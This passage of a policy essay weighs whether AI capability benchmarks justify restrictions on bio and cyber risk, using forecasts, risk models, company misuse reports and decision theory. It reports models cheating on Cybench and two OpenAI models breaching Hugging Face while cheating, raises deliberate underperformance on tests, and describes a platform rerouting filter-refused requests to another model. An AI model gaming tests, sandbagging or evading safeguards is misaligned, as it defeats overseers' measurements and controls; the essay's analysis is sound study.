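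Defenders of restrictions can point to the 2025 experts' estimates of how safeguards would change the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, their median risk estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also had to keep the weights of the most advanced models private and protect those models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. However, the 0.4% estimate assumes all of these measures together, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from keeping weights private. DNA screening also places no restriction on AI.

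### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against basing policy on estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument, if extended, would also count against using any of these figures in policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Astronomers use both for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts to calculate how often large ones occur. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The high end of the experts' range and the low end of the superforecasters'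 differed by a factor of at least 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, which is usually why people trust their judgement, can't show whether their estimates for rare events are reliable. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another does too, but never gives a figure below 1%. The second will badly overestimate one-in-a-million risks, but showing this reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts with a common scoring method, and around a trillion with another.

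Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about events that rare, about a thousand questions would be enough. Someone who says 1% a thousand times, and sees five of the events happen, has visibly overestimated, so a habit of exaggerating small risks can be detected in principle. It is harder to find a thousand rare events similar enough to an AI-assisted attack for the record to be informative, mainly because of the lack of comparable cases, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's first point.

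They also suspect that the forecasts tend to be too high. People worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and some scoring methods impose an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, which encourages high guesses. There is a hint of a difference between experts and generalists in biology. Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally gave lower figures for catastrophic biological risks than biorisk experts did. But the two groups largely agreed in the 2025 study.

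Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies only partly to biology. Natural epidemics provide data on how many people an outbreak might kill, but there is little data on how often someone will try to start one. A forecast about a laboratory trial can be checked within months, unlike a forecast about extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept checkable forecasts of AI milestones. Their objection applies mainly to using the trial to estimate the yearly risk of an outbreak.

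They also predicted that published medians would anchor later forecasts, which might then converge without much new evidence. Forecasts in the trial survey did converge. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and to other people's predictions, but respondents saw both before answering again, so it is unclear how much they learned and how much they just moved towards the group.

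Defenders of forecasting reply that an official who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, and nobody can tell what would prove it wrong. Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raised a different objection to their argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, then Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse. Englander is right about that claim. But his objection does not make the forecasts more reliable, and Narayanan and Kapoor could give up the claim and still say that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to supply the evidence.

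### From a test score to expected harm

A single figure such as 0.3% gives a critic little to argue with. Risk models break it into parts. The basic formula is:

Expected harm per year = number of attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

To estimate what AI adds, modelers calculate this with and without AI and take the difference. If there are several kinds of attack, they do so for each and add up the results.

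*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns the formula into a procedure. Analysts choose scenarios, divide each into steps, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick an indicator, such as a test score, and ask experts how a given score would change each estimate. Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a range of possible harm. The result might be a 90% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

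Experts use their judgement to convert a benchmark score into a probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of computer crime. Security experts saw the hardest exercise that a hypothetical model could solve on Cybench, a hacking test, and estimated the chance that criminals with that model would succeed in creating malware. They started from professional forecasters' estimate of 25% without AI. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

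In this small pilot, seven experts answered every question, with about 15 minutes for each. The researchers excluded two experts' answers because those two had misunderstood the questions, but the remaining estimates still differed widely. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models have since solved about 93% of Cybench, so the pilot's higher range may describe models people already use.

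Predictions about computer crime can be checked, because there are many attacks every year and victims and insurers record some of the losses. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and the losses hardly change, the model is wrong. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer numbers to words such as "significantly".

### Why one large gain may matter little

Models of biological attacks usually multiply the chances of several stages, because an attacker who fails at one stage fails altogether. Suppose an attack has four stages, with ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success. All the numbers here are invented:

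| Case | Planning | Materials | Laboratory work | Delivery | Overall chance | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 0.12% | 12 |
| AI makes planning perfect | 100% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 0.15% | 15 |
| AI helps in the laboratory | 80% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.48% | 48 |
| AI helps a little everywhere | 90% | 45% | 10% | 15% | 0.61% | 61 |

A model that answered every planning question perfectly would raise expected deaths only from 12 to 15, because most attackers could already plan, even though its score on a written test might have gone from poor to perfect. This arithmetic underlies Peppin and colleagues' argument that access to information is only an early step in a long process.

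The argument works only for stages that were already easy. Anterola and colleagues write that even very large gains in information may not substantially raise the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. The absolute chance does stay low, but a four-fold gain at any stage multiplies expected harm by four, however difficult the other stages are. If only 20% of attackers could plan without AI, and a model raised this to 80%, expected deaths in the example would go from 3 to 12. One therefore has to know how many people were failing at the stage where AI helps before taking reassurance from the difficulty of the others.

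Alternative routes weaken the reassurance further. Suppose the 30% chance of getting the materials applies to only one route, and an attacker could also try two others, with chances of 30% and 20%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about 61%, and expected deaths without AI double from 12 to 24. Closing one of the 30% routes would still leave a 44% chance of getting the materials. Anterola and colleagues think both acquisition and delivery may work like this, so a model with a single small probability for each would understate the risk. However, the calculation assumes that an attacker can try every route, which would not be true if the police arrested them after the first attempt.

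Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also mislead if experts judge each stage in isolation. People who have got through the laboratory stage are more skilled than the average attacker, and probably more likely to manage the next stage. Experts should therefore estimate each stage's probability for people who have completed all the earlier ones, because estimates for an average attacker would make the product too low.

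### A worked model of biological risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied a model of this kind to a scenario in which an individual or very small group causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He supposed that a future trial showed AI raising the share of science graduates able to complete a demanding virology task by ten percentage points, and that AI also helped people produce satisfactory plans. He estimated that, before any new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000. His 90% range for the 14,000 estimate was about 1,000 to 305,000.

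Some of the increase came from assuming that more people would attempt an attack if they thought they could succeed. The model multiplies the share who attempt an attack by their success rate, so raising both has a larger effect than raising either alone. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000. When he raised only the share who would attempt an attack, to one in a million, they stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, they exceeded 100,000. A laboratory trial can measure the success rate but not the willingness to attack.

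Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were similar to Righetti's, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had first read a draft of his reasoning, which may have drawn their estimates towards his. Even so, some individuals' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew over the steps of the model. The reviewers' typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for expected deaths.

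Righetti's 0.15% and the 2025 survey's 0.3% don't independently support each other, because Righetti was an author of the survey and used some of its answers in his model. The two figures also cover different events, since the survey included every kind of human-caused epidemic but only those with more than 100,000 deaths.

The model does have one clear advantage over a threshold such as "significantly help", because it specifies a worrying result that can be compared with the result of a real trial. In Active Site's trial, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups on the core tasks was roughly −9 to +6 percentage points, which excludes a ten-point gain. The tasks and participants differed slightly from those Righetti specified, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not met his condition for novices.

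### A biological model without a number

Anterola and colleagues try to turn the companies' thresholds into a common standard based on expected harm. For biology, they describe the stages of an attack but give no figure for expected harm, leaving the number of attempts and the harm per success blank. There have been effectively no sophisticated modern attacks, nobody has observed the chance of completing every stage, and the number of deaths per success is hypothetical. Experts could supply values, but they write that nothing can validate those values "against attacks that have never happened".

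They describe a usable trigger. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine the estimates in repeated simulations. The trigger would fire if the 90th percentile exceeded some limit, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success, and if the gain came at the stages that now stop people. Read literally, this means acting when at least one simulation in ten shows more than a doubling. That is a choice about how cautious to be and does not follow from any measurement.

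This trigger would require expert-level performance on the Virology Capabilities Test, but models already meet that condition, so Anterola and colleagues say it "does no triggering work on its own". Their assessment supports the critics' complaint about the best-known biological proxy, even though they want common thresholds.

For computer crime, the same paper does give numbers, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. It then multiplies this figure by a factor that depends on the type of release. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and can be more than 1 for open weights.

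The paper plainly presents these multipliers as its authors' own priors, meaning values assumed before having measurements, and its results depend heavily on them. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, vetted access would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Across the range of cybercrime costs, that target varies from 0.7% to 7%. It is unknown whether any real vetting system achieves this. Critics of restrictions on open weights can also point out that the model cannot show that publishing weights increases harm, because it assumes this.

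The $68 billion estimate also leaves out any benefit to defenders, who can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses. When Anterola and colleagues offset up to three quarters of the harm from common crimes such as phishing, the total was still about $31 billion. Their conclusion that public access would cause more than $1 billion in harm therefore still holds, but it depends on their assumptions about how many more attacks AI would cause. Their lowest proposed trigger doesn't rely on the dollar figures. It is met when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no model had done before 2026.

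### What writing down the intuitions achieves

Putting numbers on intuitions mostly exposes the lack of evidence behind them. Multiplying guesses does not turn them into evidence, and it compounds their errors. If each of six independent guesses is typically wrong by a factor of three, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 15. Numbers alone do not make forecasters accountable either. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, a forecast that no single outcome could have shown to be wrong.

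Numerical forecasts are more useful for the parts of the chain that people can observe, because evidence can correct them. Forecasters predicted a success rate of 27% in the laboratory, the trial found 5%, and most forecasters then lowered their expectations for later trials. Forecasts of losses from computer crime could be corrected in the same way. This partly answers the charge that thresholds rest on intuition, but it doesn't help with estimates of how many people would attempt a biological attack, because there is almost nothing to observe.

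Making the estimates visible still has some value. Someone who thinks open weights add no danger can set that multiplier to 1 and see whether the conclusion changes. Two people who disagree about a restriction can find out which estimate they disagree about. Most existing thresholds don't allow even this. Anterola and colleagues say the companies produced them "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", so an outsider who doubts a threshold usually has no estimate of attempts, success or harm to dispute.

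## Observed misuse and the absence of attacks

Risk models of biological attacks have the least data on how many people would attempt one. AI companies can see a little of what such people might do by inspecting the requests users send to their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it concerns hacking, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons, but one chapter presents five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The company wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

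### Five research projects

In all five cases, working scientists used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

| Research | Help from Claude | Effect of Anthropic's biology filter |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Editing of research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Kept the researcher on weaker models |
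| How orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms, with painkillers as one aim | A catalogue of toxins and software to optimize them | Let most of it through |
| Redesign of several toxins | Computational design and progress reports | Let most of it through |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform's developers had built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

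The filter let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned those accounts for breaking its regional rules. In the toxin case, the researcher had told Claude to keep the toxin descriptions vague in official progress reports.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company did not say how many had that potential. Anthropic chose the five published cases because they were interesting, so they don't provide a rate of misuse either.

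### Weapons work or ordinary science

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before their release, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic, however, wrote that it did not claim the researchers intended harm.

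Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can determine from the cases "what, if any, relationship this research had" to a state weapons programme. The pathogens Anthropic described are current threats to public health, so scientists have good reasons to study them. A military institute's involvement doesn't prove a link to weapons either, since the American military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz thought the researchers might have evaded Anthropic's controls to keep their work secret, which can be a sign of weapons work, or only because they wanted to use the best tools available. To judge, he would look at the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and other evidence of an active weapons programme.

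Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't make those checks. Weber may have had other reasons for his view, but the published evidence better supports Koblentz's caution.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but warned that its efforts were voluntary and that no American policy requires developers to assess frontier models for such risks. He told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models. His recommendation does not depend on whether any of the five projects was weapons work, but it does require reviewers to have tests that measure something relevant, and the critics doubt that they do.

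### Why the logs cannot validate a test

The cases are good evidence that trained scientists seek help from leading models with research on dangerous pathogens, and will go to some trouble to get it. It is hard to judge uplift from them, because nobody observed the same projects without Claude, and Anthropic saw conversations and documents, not the results of an attack. For the bird flu project, the company estimated that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical. Getting a grant application written in an hour saves a virologist time, but the virologist could have written it without help.

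The logs also don't show whether test scores predict misuse. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5 because filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the topic. In May 2025, Anthropic had left Sonnet 4 under ordinary safeguards while putting the higher-scoring Opus 4 under stricter ones. The safeguards moved the researcher's work to weaker models, so comparing test scores with worrying use in these logs could make weaker models seem more dangerous.

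Less information is available about OpenAI's users. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation into ChatGPT's use in the summer of 2025. Most of the requests concerned poisons, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers requests to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real. An accurate answer to such a request is more direct evidence of risk than a high test score, but it does not show whether the user could carry out the remaining steps needed to cause harm.

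Even a completed attack may be weak evidence of uplift. Pearl also mentions a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles and then used the motorcycles in a successful attack. He thinks a good book on the subject would probably have helped them as much.

One company's logs may also record only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages.

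### What three quiet years would prove

Models have outscored expert virologists since early 2025, and no known AI-assisted biological attack has followed. Critics can argue that if these scores indicated danger, an attack should have happened by now.

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 0.3% under one hypothesis and 1.5% under another. These figures match the median expert's estimates in the 2025 survey, without and with the assumption that models equal top virologists. The chance of three years without an attack is then about 99.1% (0.997³) under the first hypothesis and about 95.6% (0.985³) under the second, a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 in favour of the lower risk. Someone who had considered the two hypotheses equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 51%.

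At that rate, about 190 years without an attack would favour the lower hypothesis by a factor of ten. A single attack would favour the higher hypothesis by a factor of five, and offsetting it would take about 133 years without another. The absence of attacks so far therefore does not show whether the virology score is a valid proxy.

Critics can fairly cite the absence of attacks against predictions of imminent catastrophe. If the yearly chance of an attack were 30%, the probability of three years without one would be only 34%. Three such years would be almost three times as likely if the yearly chance were 0.3%. But a restriction may be worth having at a yearly risk far below 30%, because the harm could be so large.

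Safeguards weaken the inference further. Suppose they reduce the risk of an attack from 1.5% a year to 0.4%. The comparison is then between 0.4% and 0.3%, and three years without an attack would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.003.

Critics can reasonably reply that safeguards do not cover every model. The chikungunya platform, for example, could send its refused requests to other models. If equally capable models circulated without safeguards for many years and no attacks followed, safeguards would become a poor explanation for the absence of attacks. That test would be slow for the same reason as before, and because preparing an attack takes time. People might also mistake the deliberate release of a virus that already circulates for a natural outbreak.

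### Hacking tests and real attacks

There are far more outcomes to count in computer crime. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures of 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. If AI raised the number of complaints by 5%, that would add about 43,000 a year. If the complaints were independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 900.

It is hard to tell why the number of complaints changes. Complaints can rise because criminals have better tools or because more victims report crimes, and they can fall because companies improve their defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers increasingly report attackers using their models, but that incident reports are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

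The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* explains why. Most attacks never become public, and the essay cites a Justice Department finding that 15% of cybercrime is reported to the police. Investigators often struggle to tell from the traces of an attack whether AI was involved. Developers' logs are the clearest source, but they don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines. The essay predicts that the evidence will get worse as attackers leave the monitored services, so now may be the best time to compare tests with outcomes.

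No published study appears to have compared models' scores on hacking tests with the number or cost of later attacks. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) both warn against treating test scores as estimates of real-world risk. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* also cites the UK government's AI security institute, which found that models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% in two years. Reports of AI-assisted attacks have also become more common, but the fact that both increased is weak evidence that test scores predict attacks.

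Some scores also overstate ability. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 challenges from Cybench, the hacking test used in the pilot study of risk modelling. They checked the record of every attempt for cheating, such as looking up the answer online. When models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it, and it inflated scores by as much as five times. The strictest instruction against cheating cut the share of attempts that involved it from 33.0% to 8.5% without lowering the solve rate. A developer can therefore fix much of this problem simply by telling models not to cheat, but anyone who forecast damage from uncorrected scores may have started from the wrong number.

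*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to real outcomes. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. This rise could reflect worse misuse as models improved, but the paper acknowledges that better detection may explain part of it, and the analysis includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. Up to 35 of the 100 points depend on how much the model could help and how the user reached it, so a more capable model can raise the score without any extra damage.

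The same analysis tested two measures that security analysts have traditionally used to judge attackers, their technical skill and the number of techniques they use. Guru and colleagues found that these had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.27 with risk, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For skill, they first removed its contribution to the risk score to avoid counting it twice. Whether people used the model for work inside a victim's network was a better indicator of risk. This shows that researchers can check a plausible proxy and find it weak, although the study measured risk by Anthropic's own score and not by victims' losses.

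An accident in July 2026 provided a more direct check on what the tests measure. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that earlier results had given people reason to expect that models could do this. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had consistently taken over a realistic simulation of a company network, a task that would take human experts several working days.

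The accident is strong evidence that high hacking scores can reflect an ability that works outside the test, but much weaker evidence that the scores predict crime. No criminal was involved, and the models were running without their usual safeguards. Epoch AI also made its argument after the event, so it counts for less than a forecast published beforehand would.

Access limits also complicate the comparison. Epoch AI thinks the most capable models have so far mainly helped defenders, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who can use the models' full abilities. In its threat report, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, only with less capable ones. A simple comparison might therefore show the highest-scoring models doing the least damage.

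A fairer study would compare models released on similar terms, or track losses after an open-weight model reached a score that only restricted models had reached before. As of July, Epoch AI judged that no open-weight model matched Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking ability. When one does, researchers who have recorded their predictions in advance will have a better test of the proxy than they are likely to get in biology.

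### Near misses and warning signs

Researchers who study rare disasters often count the events that come before them. Suppose one serious attempt in 100 ends in a biological attack. The two hypotheses from the earlier example, a 0.3% and a 1.5% chance of an attack each year, then imply averages of 0.3 and 1.5 attempts a year. If investigators could detect every attempt, three years without one would favour the lower hypothesis by a factor of about 37, compared with 1.04 for three years without an attack. If they detected only one attempt in ten, the factor would fall from 37 to about 1.4. Counting attempts could therefore be much more informative than counting attacks, but only with good detection. It would also miss the effect of a model that made attempts more likely to succeed but no more common.

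Some near misses have already come to light outside biology. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a wide scale, using attack code that Google believes AI helped to develop. Google found the flaw first and may have prevented the attack. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired it. The test apparently failed, since the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why. This case is more informative than a request alone because it shows how far the group got.

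In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) wants governments to agree on such signs before they appear. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked Panjabi whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi recalls advising him to wait. His team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would be the trigger, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

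He proposes three signs for AI and biology, each with an action:

| Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated genetic sequence from a supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
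| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories, and of machines that make DNA |

None of the signs is a model answering a dangerous question. Panjabi says the step to watch is the move from a digital design to physical work, and that AI has not yet removed the barriers there. The critics also think the difficulty lies there. If people agreed on the signs in advance, the critics would have less reason to call a restriction based on them arbitrary.

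The proposal needs more work before it can serve as a set of triggers. The second sign is supposed to prompt watermarking and tracing, but officials would need both already in place to reliably recognize an AI-generated sequence. The word "substantially" in the third sign is as vague as the wording of developers' thresholds, though a laboratory trial with a stated minimum gain could make it precise.

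Panjabi's bird flu example also had an advantage that the AI signs lack. A flu pandemic requires sustained transmission between people, so nobody had to validate such transmission as a warning sign. An order for a worrying sequence, by contrast, could come from a vaccine laboratory, so officials would need to know how often such orders are innocent before deciding how much one should alarm them. Suppliers' records could help them find out without waiting for an attack.

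## Whether a restriction needs a validated trigger

Nobody knows how often a high virology score or a suspicious DNA order precedes an attack, and that is unlikely to change soon. According to step 3 of the critics' argument, this makes a restriction triggered by either one arbitrary. We can check that inference with decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, because it separates how accurate a test is from whether acting on the result is worthwhile.

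### What a weak test can do

Suppose restricting a model causes society a loss of 1 unit but prevents a loss of 20 units if the model is dangerous. The expected benefit of the restriction then exceeds the loss it causes when the chance of danger is above 1 in 20, or 5%. If officials put the chance at 4% before any testing, they should not restrict the model.

Suppose they now have a poor test, which flags 90% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 40 are dangerous, and the test flags 36 of those along with 480 of the 960 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 36 in 516 chance of being dangerous, or about 7%, and restricting it is worthwhile. A model that the test clears has a 4 in 484 chance of being dangerous, or under 1%.

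| Policy for 1,000 models | Cost of restrictions | Losses from unrestricted dangerous models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict none | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Restrict all | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Restrict half, chosen at random | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Restrict the flagged models | 516 | 80 | 596 |

Acting on the test results in the lowest loss of any policy in the table, even though about 93% of the models it flags are harmless.

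Restricting models at random is worse than doing nothing. For a restriction to break even, a flag has to raise the odds that a model is dangerous from 4:96 (a 4% chance) to 5:95 (a 5% chance). A flag multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so the break-even ratio is about 1.26. The poor test exceeds this, with a ratio of 1.8 (90 divided by 50). A random choice has a ratio of 1, because it picks out dangerous and harmless models at the same rate. A saturated test also falls short, since its ratio is close to 1.

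So step 3 is false as a general rule. But a critic could reply that the example supplies the 90% and 50% figures, and that anyone who knew them would already have validated the test.

### When nobody knows the numbers

Officials can still act sensibly on a test they are unsure of. Suppose they give the test a 50% chance of working as described and a 50% chance of being worthless, flagging half of all models whether or not they are dangerous. They should then expect it to flag 70% of dangerous models. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.4, and the chance of danger after a flag is about 5.5%, still above the 5% line. In this example, restricting flagged models is worthwhile if officials think the test has at least a one-in-three chance of working.

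The case is weaker if the test might flag dangerous models less often than harmless ones. This could happen if a capable model recognizes the test and deliberately does badly on it. If the test were equally likely to flag 90% of dangerous models or only 10%, a flag would carry no information.

The starting estimate matters as much as the test. With a ratio of 1.8, the result changes the decision only if officials begin with a chance of danger between about 3% and 21%, roughly a sevenfold range. Below that range, even a flagged model isn't worth restricting, and above it, even a cleared model is worth restricting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey about the laboratory trial, the upper and lower quarters of respondents differed by a factor of at least 200 on the yearly risk of a major outbreak. Outbreak risk is a different quantity, but people who disagree so much about it are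 unlikely to agree on a starting estimate for a model.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. After a flag, the restriction is worthwhile only if the loss it would avert is more than about 14 times the burden it imposes. Uncertainty about the starting chance, the test's likelihood ratio and the size of the loss compounds. If the starting chance is 1%, the test is uninformative and the loss is 5 times the burden, then the burden is 20 times the expected loss averted. If the starting chance is 10%, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the loss is 100 times the burden, then the expected loss averted is 25 times the burden.

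The critics' case is strongest here, because an official who may choose any inputs within those ranges can justify either decision, and no outsider can show that the choice was wrong. The calculation then looks rigorous, but the official's intuition determines the decision.

The same uncertainty gives no reason to release the model, however. To favour release when the numbers don't settle the question, a critic needs a further principle, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that whoever limits people's freedom must justify doing so. In the example, this principle would mean counting each unit of loss from a restriction as more than one. At a weight of about 1.4, restriction and release come out equal for a flagged model, and any higher weight favours release. A modest presumption in favour of freedom is therefore enough to stop this test from justifying a restriction. It would not be enough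 if a test raised the chance of danger to 30%, even if nobody had validated that test against real attacks.

The burden of the measure matters in the same way. If a registration form imposed a burden of 0.01 units and averted the same loss, it would be worthwhile at a 0.05% chance of danger. A ban that imposed a burden of 5 units would need a 25% chance.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill in July 2026 that would put a similar comparison into federal law. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed outside assessors would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. An essay on an earlier draft, *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, calls this a cost-benefit judgement and warns that such assessments tend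 to become box-ticking unless the standard sets a minimum requirement. The warning seems right, because without agreed numbers an assessor could approve almost any model by assuming large benefits.

### Very large losses and precaution

A large enough loss, by contrast, makes the test irrelevant. In the example, once the loss is more than 121 times the cost of the restriction, officials should restrict even the models that the test clears. If the loss is a million times the cost, a one-in-a-million chance of danger is enough to justify the restriction. No realistic test could bring the estimated chance that low, so this reasoning would support almost any restriction on almost any technology.

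An argument that works equally well for every restriction is flawed. One flaw is that the calculation counts an enormous loss from releasing a model but none from restricting it. A restricted model might have helped researchers find a treatment for the next pandemic. If the chance of that is also one in a million, and the benefit is as large as the feared loss, the two cancel. The decision then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell.

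People who want governments to act early often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a mild and a strict version. Under the mild version, which appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The worked example is consistent with this version. Under the strict version, nobody may do something potentially catastrophic until they have shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that the strict version forbids everything, including precautions, because precautions carry risks of their own.

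The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and his co-authors tried in 2014 to defend a strong precautionary principle by limiting it to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. An engineered pandemic might qualify. But this limit doesn't identify which models contribute to such harm, so a regulator would still need some reason to restrict one model and not another. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor reject the principle for AI altogether.

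### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Narayanan and 14 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, and a version followed in *Science* in 2025. They argued that "highly committal policy" should address risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. They proposed four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, went further, arguing that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI.

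The best reason for a high standard is that rules outlast the evidence behind them. Bengio and colleagues warn against waiting too long, but they add that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. The compute threshold illustrates this risk, since legislators have copied it several times without anyone having tested it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept SB 1047's figure of 10²⁶ operations, for which Hooker had found no justification. The FRONTIER Act is evidently meant to use the same figure, and would let a federal official raise it but not lower it.

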